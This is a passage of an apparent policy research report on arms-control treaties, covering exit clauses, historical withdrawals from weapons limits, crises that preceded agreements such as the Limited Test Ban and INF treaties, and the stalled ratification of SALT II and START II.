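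Negotiators therefore have to decide how hard leaving should be. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties on all subjects. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not, which is surprising next to the seven treaties in the table. The sample consists mostly of two-party treaties, and "security" covers much more than limits on weapons. In a later sample, Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70% of agreements. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no clause for temporary relief and no end date.

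Koremenos and Nau also studied two kinds of delay. A notice period runs from a state's announcement that it will leave to its exit. A waiting period runs from the start of the treaty, and no state may leave before it ends. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that they found longer notice periods in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each party would gain by cheating while the others complied. They found longer waiting periods in treaties with a commitment problem, where a government fears that it or its successor will be tempted to break the promise.

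Three of the seven treaties in the table require only three months' notice, although by this logic arms control should have long notice periods, because it is about as clear an enforcement problem as exists. The usual length across treaties is six or twelve months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts a four-month period at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed, so three months is near the short end.

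The likely reason is that a notice period protects the states that stay at the expense of the one that leaves, and the states that negotiated the nuclear treaties seem to have worried more about being unable to leave in time than about another state leaving with little warning. A state with five months to respond to a threat would have two months to act lawfully after three months' notice, but twelve months' notice would free it seven months too late. A notice period also gives the remaining states more time to prepare. If a departing state needs a year to build a weapon and starts only once it is out, three months' notice gives the others 15 months of warning. If it had instead cheated in secret and been caught after three months, they would have had nine.

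Treaty exits have been less dramatic than the debate suggests. Helfer counted 1,546 exits from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5%, lost any members, and those lost about eight on average. Many of the departures were friendly, because states left an old convention when they joined its replacement. The figures cover every subject from whaling to labour law, so they don't measure how often fear drives states out of arms treaties, but they do show that a treaty rarely loses most of its members just because it has an exit clause.

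Treaties that forbid exit outright are rarer still. In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Helfer (2019) knew of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal. But several older agreements limited a state's weapons permanently or until a fixed date, and gave it no right to withdraw. Four of them later came under strain.

### Russia and the Black Sea, 1870

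The Treaty of Paris ended the Crimean War in 1856 on terms that Russia hated. It closed the Black Sea to warships "in perpetuity" and forbade Russia and the Ottoman Empire to keep naval arsenals on its shores. A side agreement allowed each of them ten small vessels for coastal service, and neither could cancel or change it without the consent of the treaty's signatories. Two weeks later Britain, France and Austria promised one another that they would treat any breach of the treaty as a cause for war.

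Prussia captured the French emperor at Sedan on 2 September 1870, leaving France, one of the three enforcers, unable to act. At the end of October the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, informed the other powers that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the Black Sea limits. He complained that others had already broken the treaty, and that ironclad warships, which nobody had foreseen in 1856, had made Russia's undefended coast more vulnerable. The ironclad argument would probably have failed under the modern Article 62, because ironclads made the limits more dangerous for Russia without changing what Russia had to do.

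Britain objected more to the method than to the result. Its foreign secretary, Lord Granville, replied that if a single party could release itself, no treaty would be worth anything. The British hinted at war, and Prussia, which wanted Russian goodwill and was still besieging Paris, proposed a conference. When it opened in London in January 1871, the powers, including Russia, signed a declaration that "no Power can liberate itself from the engagements of a Treaty" without the others' consent. In March the same powers consented and abolished the Black Sea limits.

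The declaration was partly a face-saving fiction, but Russia did have to come to London, accept the principle and negotiate over the Straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, where the Sultan gained more freedom to admit friendly warships. Russia was also slow to use what it had won, and still had almost no battle fleet in the Black Sea when it went to war with the Ottomans in 1877. Gorchakov had acted because defiance now carried little risk, rather than in response to a new danger.

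### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty, 1934

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. Under Article XXIII, no state could end the treaty before 31 December 1936. To end it on that date, a state had to give two years' notice, which would end the treaty for all five powers.

The negotiators had allowed for shocks. If a state thought that changed circumstances had seriously affected its naval security, it could call the others to a conference, though any amendment needed their agreement. A state at war could suspend most of its obligations while the fighting lasted, which is the reverse of the rule in the Mine Ban Convention. The naval powers assumed that no government would keep peacetime limits in a war for survival.

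Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. No single shock clearly explains the decision. The Japanese army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan had announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations over the criticism that followed, so its growing isolation was largely its own doing. Officers who resented Japan's inferior ratio had also gained control of the navy. Domestic politics explains the notice at least as well as any new threat does.

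The other powers did not dispute Japan's right to end the treaty, but they refused its demand for an equal fleet. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States then agreed on new limits on the size of individual ships, which they could exceed if a country outside the agreement did. They used this exception in 1938 to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

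The Washington treaty's fixed term seems to have restrained Japan on the largest ships. Japanese designers were working on the battleship *Yamato* by 1934, but the yard laid down the hull only in November 1937, after the treaty had expired. The term was less effective on cruisers, because Japan had quietly built several above the 10,000-ton limit. Finke treats the treaty as relatively successful, and would leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outside state could catch up. The comparison is fair for battleships, but Japan accepted the fixed term in 1922, when the treaty also stopped an American building programme that Japan could not have matched. It would hardly have signed the same text in 1934.

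### Turkey and the Straits, 1936

A convention signed at Lausanne in 1923 required Turkey to keep troops and fortifications away from the shores of the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles. In exchange, Britain, France, Italy and Japan promised to help defend the zone through the League of Nations. The convention had no end date and no article allowing withdrawal.

By 1936 that guarantee gave Turkey almost no protection. Italy had invaded Ethiopia the previous October and was fortifying islands off the Turkish coast, and Japan had left the League. Turkey had asked for permission to fortify the Straits as early as 1933, without success. In April 1936, a month after Germany sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland without seeking consent, Turkey sent the parties a note requesting a new agreement. It argued that circumstances had changed since 1923 and that it no longer had the protection for which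 it had accepted the limits. Of the four cases, this one fits Article 62 best, because the guarantee was plausibly an essential basis of Turkey's consent.

The British government, which now wanted Turkish friendship in the Mediterranean, welcomed the request and praised Turkey for asking. Every party except Italy attended a conference in Montreux, Switzerland, and reached agreement in four weeks. Turkish troops moved into the zone at once, and Italy accepted the result in 1938.

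The other states also gained, because they used the conference to rewrite the rules for warships passing through the Straits. Unlike the old convention, the new one included a right to leave after twenty years, with two years' notice. No state has used that right in the ninety years since. This is only one case, and Turkey benefits a good deal from the rules, but it is what we would expect from the insurance argument.

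### Finland and its peace treaty, 1990

Finland fought alongside Germany against the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1944. The 1947 peace treaty limited its army to 34,400 men, its navy to 10,000 tons and its air force to 60 aircraft. It also banned submarines, bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons. Like the Lausanne convention, the treaty had no article on withdrawal. In the early 1960s Finland obtained a small relaxation when Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to interpret the treaty as permitting defensive missiles.

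In September 1990 the four wartime allies signed the treaty that restored full sovereignty to a united Germany. Nine days later the Finnish government declared that the military limits in its own peace treaty, except the ban on nuclear weapons, had lost their meaning. Finland informed Britain and the Soviet Union without asking for a conference or waiting for permission, and neither contested the declaration. In 1992 Finland ordered 64 American fighter jets, four more than the treaty would have allowed in total.

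In 1990 Finland did roughly what Gorchakov had done in 1870, openly and in a single government decision. The Soviet Union was in no condition to insist on the limits, and no one else wanted them. The reaction differed from that of 1870 mainly because no one worried about a Finnish fleet the way Britain had worried about a Russian one.

### What the ban on leaving changed

Three of the four states had no right to leave, and all three got rid of the limits. A ban on exit did not keep determined states in, but it did affect how they left. A state with an exit clause only has to give notice and explain its decision. Russia and Turkey both had to bargain, and each time the other powers obtained new rules for the Straits. Turkey bargained before dropping its limits. Russia dropped its limits first and bargained after a war scare.

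A treaty without an exit clause also depends heavily on the states that enforce it. Only Turkey acted mainly because it had become less safe. Russia and Finland acted when a shock had weakened the states that might have stopped them. A treaty that bans exit can therefore fail either because a state under limits becomes frightened or because that state's old opponents become distracted.

A state may also cheat while formally remaining in a treaty. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men after the First World War and gave Germany no way to withdraw. Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union for years before Hitler openly repudiated the limits in 1935. Helfer argues that exit clauses reduce this danger by encouraging honesty, though the case of Japan's cruisers suggests that a state may cheat even when it expects a lawful chance to leave.

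These cases are a weak basis for generalising. Victors imposed the Black Sea and Finnish limits on defeated states, and Turkey accepted the demilitarized Straits as part of a larger peace settlement, so these states had grievances from the start. Only the Washington treaty resembles modern arms control, which rivals join voluntarily, and its parties forbade exit for just fourteen years. States that are free to choose may seldom accept a permanent ban on leaving, in which case there will rarely be a fair test of one.

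Failures are also easier to notice than successes. On the same day in 1856 that Russia accepted the Black Sea limits, it promised Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands, which lie between Sweden and Finland. Ten states renewed and widened that ban in 1921, in a convention meant to remain in force whatever changes occurred in the Baltic. Russia fortified the islands in the First World War and Finland put troops there in the Second, but the islands were demilitarized again after each war and remain so even with Finland now in NATO. The limits have probably survived because each neighbour has feared the others' guns on Åland more than it has wanted to place its own there.

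## Case histories: crises that made states readier to sign

In a few cases, rival states have voluntarily accepted arms limits within months or years of a serious crisis. These agreements test Gray's paradox, so what the states gave up matters as well as how soon they signed.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The medium-range missiles there could fly 1,020 nautical miles, or about 1,890 kilometres. If we ignore air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, a missile on the path that needs the least launch speed takes

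*flight time = √(2 × range / g)*

where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. For these missiles the result is √(2 × 1,890,000 / 9.8), or about 620 seconds, just over 10 minutes. A missile launched from the Soviet Union took about half an hour and came over the north, where American radars could pick it up. No early-warning radar faced south.

In *The Military Significance of the Soviet Missile Bases in Cuba*, a State Department memorandum written at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Garthoff (1962) estimated that the new missiles would enlarge a Soviet first strike on the United States by over 40%. Once the bases were complete, an attack without warning might leave the United States with about 15% of its weapons. Garthoff still thought the change was very unlikely to tempt the Soviet Union into war.

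The missiles left Cuba within weeks, so the loss of warning time was brief. Discovering how easily they could end up at war was a more lasting shock to the two governments. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later described them as facing each other "each with its finger on the button", according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On 28 October, as he agreed to remove the missiles, he wrote to President Kennedy that he wanted to keep discussing disarmament. Kennedy replied the same day that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger", and gave priority to a nuclear test ban and the problem of nuclear proliferation. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes both letters. In the terms of the worked example on arms races, the crisis seems to have lowered P, the value of unrestrained arming, more than it raised T, the gain from cheating.

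The first result was the hotline, a direct telegraph link between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up on 20 June 1963. Both had proposed faster communication between heads of government before the crisis, the United States in April 1962 and the Soviet Union in July, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. But the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for complete disarmament, and Moscow would not adopt parts of the plan separately. In December 1962 the United States suggested taking such measures separately, and the two governments reached agreement six months later. The agreement limited no weapons, which must have made it easier to accept.

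### A test ban that Moscow had already refused

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been trying since 1958 to ban all tests. By Time magazine's count, they had met 353 times when the Soviet side walked out in January 1962. They disagreed mainly about inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies.

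In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered a second draft test ban treaty that did not cover underground tests and required no inspectors. The Soviet delegate promptly rejected it as an attempt to legalise underground testing, according to the Reuters report *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* in Papers Past. Less than a year later, the Soviet government signed a treaty with the same coverage.

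The crisis took months to produce this change. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, shows that Khrushchev kept refusing a limited ban until late spring 1963. He offered two or three inspections a year for a comprehensive ban. The Americans had asked for eight to ten, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five, but the two sides never agreed on a number. In June, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University that Khrushchev praised warmly. Negotiators met in Moscow in July and finished a limited treaty in under two weeks. Each side could check compliance from outside the other's territory, because a test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect.

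Burr and Montford also describe two motives that had little to do with Cuba. One was public anger over fallout, which had been building since a huge American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. The other was concern about the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to its first test, while Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb. China was also quarrelling openly with the Soviet Union, and Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy during roughly the same weeks as the test-ban talks.

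Fallout can't easily explain the timing, because people had worried about it throughout the failed talks. The Soviet quarrel with China fits the timing about as well as the missile crisis does. The quarrel and the crisis are hard to separate, since Chinese leaders had accused Khrushchev of surrendering over Cuba.

Earlier crises had damaged the same negotiations. In the spring of 1960 the sides were close to a ban that would have exempted small underground tests. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, ending hopes of agreement at that month's Paris summit. In September 1961, during a confrontation over West Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing and ended a moratorium of almost three years. The same three governments were negotiating about the same weapons during all three crises, but only the Cuban crisis was followed by a treaty. It had brought them much closer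 to nuclear war than the other two, and it had ended in a settlement in which Soviet missiles left Cuba and, under a secret promise, American missiles left Turkey.

Both sides gave up fairly little under the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that included continued underground testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The superpowers went on testing underground for about three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Burr and Montford think the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

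Meanwhile the arms race sped up. The Soviet Union had an estimated 75 launchers for intercontinental missiles during the Cuban missile crisis and about 1,500 ten years later. It had begun developing some of these missiles before October 1962, but its retreat over Cuba gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to avoid being outnumbered again. The crisis therefore pushed the United States and the Soviet Union both to sign a treaty and to build more weapons, which the treaty allowed.

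Gray could cite most of this history as support, but the Joint Chiefs saw value in atmospheric testing. They argued in April 1963 that the United States could stay ahead only by testing "in all environments".

### Latin America after the crisis

The idea of keeping nuclear weapons out of Latin America also predated the crisis. Serrano's *Common Security in Latin America* (1992) describes a 1958 Costa Rican plan that would have barred Latin American states from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, but would still have let the United States negotiate to station its own in the region. Mexico led the opposition because it saw the plan as a way to strengthen American dominance.

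Brazil raised the idea again at the United Nations shortly before the crisis. On 23 October 1962, the day after Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, the Brazilian diplomat Roberto de Oliveira Campos urged turning it into a formal resolution, which he thought would let Cuba and the Soviet Union save face (Campos 1962). Brazil soon submitted a draft without waiting for co-sponsors. Its delegation explained the hurry in a telegram of 2 November, citing the "extreme gravity" of having Soviet nuclear arms in Cuba (Wilson Center 1962).

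The Cuban missile crisis ended before the draft plan for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America could help to resolve it. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico revived the plan in a joint declaration, and Mexico took the lead. Rodriguez, in *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, argues that the crisis had made the Mexican government aware of how exposed it was. Soviet war plans included strikes on Mexican cities, to stop help from crossing the border into the United States. Regional talks ran from March 1965 to January 1967, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature that February. Its members promised to keep all nuclear weapons, including American ones, off their territory, which removed Mexico's main objection to the 1958 plan.

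Cuba, where the crisis had happened, signed only in 1995 and became a party in 2002, after every other state in the region. It objected to the American naval base at Guantánamo and to American hostility in general. A treaty could help protect Mexico from a war between two other countries by keeping weapons that might attract an attack out of the region. It offered Cuba less protection because the danger there was the United States itself, which would keep its army and nuclear weapons whatever Latin American states signed.

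### The Euromissiles

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, which could hit Western Europe from deep inside Soviet territory. Older Soviet missiles could already reach Western Europe, and the SS-20 did not greatly shorten NATO's warning time, but it was more accurate and much harder to find. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate at the same time. NATO leaders saw the plan as a response, while Soviet leaders saw it as a dangerous escalation, according to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*.

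The American missiles did reduce the Soviet Union's warning time. They included 108 Pershing IIs in West Germany, which replaced a missile that could not reach beyond the Polish-Soviet border. The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), an internal memorandum, gave the new missile a nominal range of 1,800 kilometres. It estimated that Soviet sites on the Polish border would detect the missile about 8 to 10 minutes before impact, and considered this essentially useless as warning of a nuclear attack. The formula used for the Cuban missiles gives a total flight time of about 10 minutes for the Pershing II, whose range was almost the same as theirs.

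The dispute was over whether the missile could reach Moscow, roughly 2,000 kilometres from the launch sites in southern Germany. With a range of 1,800 kilometres it would fall short, but the contractor had originally claimed a possible 2,500 kilometres, and Soviet officials knew that. Savranskaya and Blanton found in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Soviet leaders never believed the lower American estimates. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple".

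According to the CIA memorandum, Soviet complaints about the Pershing II's range and flight time also concealed a third worry. The missile was accurate enough to destroy buried command centres, so it might kill the people who would have to order a response. The memorandum describes the Soviet government as very serious about either reaching an agreement or putting the United States in a similar position, and suggests that Moscow might do both.

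When the first Pershing II missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva. Moscow announced that it would restart SS-20 deployments, move shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and send missile submarines closer to the American coast. Talks resumed in 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

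The Soviet Union had more to gain from negotiating in 1987 than in 1983, although the Pershing II was no faster. Before deployment, Soviet leaders could hope that protests in Western Europe would stop it, and continuing to negotiate after the missiles arrived would have looked like acceptance. But once the missiles were in place and the protests had failed, an agreement was the only realistic way to get rid of them.

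### How much was due to Gorbachev

In the summer of 1982 the chief US and Soviet negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out an informal deal on a walk in the Jura Mountains. The United States would have cancelled the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would have kept 75 intermediate-range launchers in Europe. Both governments rejected it. The Soviet leaders of 1982 were therefore unwilling to make even moderate concessions to keep the Pershing II out of Europe.

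Gorbachev conceded far more. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. His government had at first insisted on tying the treaty to limits on Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, but he dropped this demand in February 1987. By then, Savranskaya and Blanton write, his fear of the shield had faded, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it would work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev also warned him that an INF treaty had to come soon if he wanted a larger agreement while Reagan was in office.

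In April Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile whose tested range of only 400 kilometres should have put it outside the treaty. He kept Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of the room when he agreed. The defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov.

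But others besides Gorbachev helped start the change. The Soviet government had agreed to new talks in January 1985, two months before he took office. Savranskaya and Blanton also trace a shift in military thinking back to General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972. Soviet planners had assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day, but the General Staff concluded that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50 and most would die of radiation. Akhromeyev's staff drafted the plan to abolish nuclear weapons that Gorbachev announced in January 1986. One aim of the plan was to remove the Pershing II.

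Both the generals and Gorbachev probably wanted a ban because of the Pershing II, and Moscow accepted such unequal terms because Gorbachev had come to power. The treaty counts against Gray's paradox in one respect, since the Soviet military plainly valued what it gave up. However, it was signed four years after the walkout, when relations had already improved a good deal, which fits the paradox.

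### South Africa, where the threat fell

A shock that reduces a threat can also make a state readier to sign. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s. During those years it was fighting in Angola against forces backed by Soviet arms and tens of thousands of Cuban troops, and it refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that the Cubans would leave and that Namibia, which South Africa controlled, would become independent. The Berlin Wall fell eleven months later. F. W. de Klerk, president from September 1989, ordered the weapons dismantled, and South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991.

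De Klerk told the public about the weapons only in March 1993. He said that the Cuban withdrawal, Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War had made them unnecessary, and that they had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. His government was dismantling apartheid and wanted to end the country's isolation, and joining the treaty helped. This second motive had little to do with the threat. Many observers also suspect that his government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to one led by the African National Congress.

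South Africa had faced pressure to sign since the 1970s but resisted it while the war in Angola went on. This suggests that the fall in threat was necessary, or at least very helpful. It may not have been enough by itself, because a new president took office between the Angola agreement and the decision to disarm, much as Gorbachev came to power between the Soviet walkout and the INF Treaty.

### Ukraine, where it did not

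When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine. Russia kept the codes needed to launch the missiles. In May 1992 Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time", but it took two and a half years to do so.

Ukraine's main worry after the Cold War was Russia. In the same month that Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly, the Russian parliament declared the 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine invalid. In July 1993 it claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol for Russia. That November, Ukraine's parliament approved START I with a long list of conditions. It asked for security guarantees and compensation, and declared that the promise did not bind Ukraine.

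In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations, along with American aid and security assurances. On 5 December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day. The memorandum did not commit them to defend Ukraine. If someone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories would seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

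In their law on joining the treaty, Ukraine's legislators stated that they would regard the use of force against Ukraine's territory by a nuclear-armed state as grounds for withdrawing under the supreme-interests clause. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, but Ukraine has stayed in the treaty.

South Africa gave up weapons it fully controlled, while Ukraine hesitated over weapons it could not fire without years of work and expense. The most obvious explanation is that Ukraine faced a greater threat. Fear led Ukraine to delay accession and demand more in return, but it still joined, partly because it was poor and would have lost help it needed by refusing.

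### What the agreements had in common

In all five agreements below, somebody had proposed the idea, or had already written the treaty, before the shock.

| Agreement | First proposed or opened | Shock | Signed or joined | Delay after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | April 1962 | October 1962 | June 1963 | 8 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1959 | October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months |
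| Treaty of Tlatelolco | 1958 | October 1962 | February 1967 | 4 years, 4 months |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | November 1983 | December 1987 | 4 years, 1 month |
| South Africa's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | December 1988 | July 1991 | 2 years, 7 months |

A crisis seems to help old proposals more than new ones, probably because officials have already argued about the details of the old ones. The proposals need not have been made in good faith. Some of the Americans who designed the 1981 plan to remove all intermediate-range missiles expected Moscow to refuse, and the Soviet generals who drafted the 1986 plan expected Washington to refuse.

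Governments did not sign at the moment of greatest danger. They needed time to conclude that they would face the same rival for years, which makes restraint worthwhile. They also needed verification that both sides could accept. In 1963 they avoided this problem by leaving underground tests out of the test ban. In March 1987 the Soviet Union offered inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than the Americans were willing to accept on their own territory.

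The limits also had to apply to whatever had caused the fear. The INF Treaty removed both the SS-20 and the Pershing II, and Tlatelolco barred the kind of deployment that had endangered the region. Ukraine received only promises, with no comparable limit on Russia's army.

States signed treaties in all of these cases, so the cases can't show how often a shock has that effect. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 40 crises between rivals produced 4 treaties within five years, a rate of 10%. If similar rivals signed treaties in 15% of five-year periods without a crisis, crises would be making agreement less likely, even though historians could accurately describe four that led to treaties. Such a count should also include crises that produced no treaty, such as the U-2 and Berlin crises.

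## Case histories: signed treaties whose ratification was stopped or undone

A shock can also come after a treaty is signed. Until the treaty enters into force, a government or legislature can back out without using an exit clause or giving notice, and a longer delay leaves more time for a shock to occur. If a disruptive shock has a 2% chance of occurring in any month, the chance of avoiding one is 89% over six months (0.98⁶) and 17% over 87 months. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after signing SALT II with the United States. START II was signed 87 months before the lower house of Russia's parliament approved it.

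Legislators who already oppose a treaty have an incentive to cite a recent security shock when they block it. We can therefore judge the shock's effect only if we know how many legislators supported the treaty just before it.

### SALT II: six months in the Senate

On 18 June 1979, President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers. The Soviet government had put off the summit to show its annoyance at American recognition of China, delaying the treaty by three or four months, according to *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos, 1996).

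Carter was never sure of the 67 Senate votes he needed. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that an early count by the Senate majority whip, Alan Cranston, found 40 senators strongly in favour, ten leaning that way, 30 opposed or likely to be, and 20 undecided. Carter had to keep all 50 supporters and win 17 of the 20 undecided. One doubter, John Glenn, worried that the United States could no longer monitor Soviet missile tests because it had just lost its listening posts in Iran.

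On 30 August Frank Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and was managing the treaty, disclosed that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. He said the Senate was unlikely to ratify the treaty while the brigade stayed, according to Time's *The Storm over Cuba*. The shock came only from the discovery. In *Peace and National Security Address to the Nation*, Carter (1979) said the brigade had probably been there since the mid-1970s and described it as two or three thousand men with about 40 tanks and no means of crossing the sea. He also reversed Gray's paradox, arguing that without such conflicts the two countries would not need a treaty.

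The dispute faded within two months, although the brigade stayed in Cuba. Guidry's *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (1979) reported that by late October the treaty had passed what might be its last big test in Church's committee, and that the majority leader, Robert Byrd, was inclined to vote for it. Byrd still expected a vote that year. But the dispute had used up time, and on 4 November Iranian militants took the staff of the American embassy in Tehran hostage. The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) reported that the floor debate would start in January at the earliest, and that the treaty's supporters and opponents agreed that delay helped the opponents.

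Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 2 January 1980, Carter's advisers decided to leave the SALT II treaty on the Senate's calendar without seeking a vote, according to a memorandum quoted in the notes to *Address by President Carter to the Nation*. The next day, Carter asked Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd for a delay. The White House (1980) said he still thought ratification was in the US interest, but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time" to consider the treaty.

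The invasion had therefore reduced the number of votes Carter could hope for, without changing his view of the treaty's value or the missiles it limited. Senator Gary Hart gave that explanation at the time, and a White House official told the New York Times that seeking 67 votes was "just not practical" (Mohr, 1980, *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*).

### Would the Senate have approved it anyway?

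Several witnesses thought the treaty was already lost. Reagan (1986) claimed it was clearly headed for defeat before Carter's request. General Edward Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, remembered about 55 votes in favour before the invasion. Both men had opposed the treaty, so neither is a neutral source. But according to Mohr, informal polls of uncommitted senators before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan also pointed to a serious possibility of defeat. In mid-October the administration was still short of a two-thirds majority, according to The Press' *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T* (1979).

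A letter from 19 senators is evidence on the other side. Carter answered it on 17 December, about ten days before the invasion. The signers had doubts about the treaty's terms and the military balance, and asked for talks. They also praised the administration's five-year defence plan, which Carter (1979) gratefully noted in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*. One of them was Sam Nunn, and other undecided senators were looking to him for a lead. If Rowny's figure of 55 is right and includes none of the 19, Carter needed 12 of them. Some probably wanted a reason to vote no, but others seem to have made their support conditional on more military spending, which Carter had started to provide.

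Oyos concludes that the outcome for SALT II was too close to call when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan settled it. That may overstate the treaty's chances, since Carter was unpopular and the debate was running into an election year. SALT II probably had a less than even chance of ratification on Christmas Eve and almost none by New Year, so the invasion did much less damage than the usual account of its killing the treaty implies.

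A name-by-name list of how senators intended to vote in mid-December 1979 would nearly settle the matter. The State Department's documentary history of SALT II is a good place to look for one, because it covers the administration's plans for answering the 19 senators, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*.

### Seven years of limits without a treaty

The two governments kept observing most of SALT II's limits, although either could have stopped without a notice period. Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, decided in 1982 not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within the limits.

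On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT II limits would no longer guide American forces. He cited a forbidden new Soviet missile, the SS-25, and the coding of missile-test data, which made the treaty harder to verify. The United States exceeded the limits late that year, when it fitted cruise missiles to its 131st B-52 bomber. By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it, since its term ended on 31 December 1985.

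The invasion of Afghanistan stopped the vote, but restraint under the treaty continued through more than six years of the Soviet war there. That restraint required little sacrifice, however. Reagan complained that the treaty let each side have 820 land-based launchers for missiles with several warheads, when the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600 at the time of signing. Soviet missile warheads rose from about 7,000 to over 9,000 under these limits. Senate support for the limits grew over time. In October 1987 the Senate voted 55 to 44 against setting aside a proposal that would have forced Reagan to return to key parts of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987) reported.

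### START II and the Russian parliament

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which made up the core of Russia's force. Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, in June 1995, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II* (2020). The US Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996.

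Duma deputies objected to START II long before any bombing. They disliked NATO's plan to admit Central European states and doubted that the United States would keep to the ABM Treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* explains. In February 1997, a Communist-led coalition vowed to block START II if NATO expanded, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Start II Ratification*.

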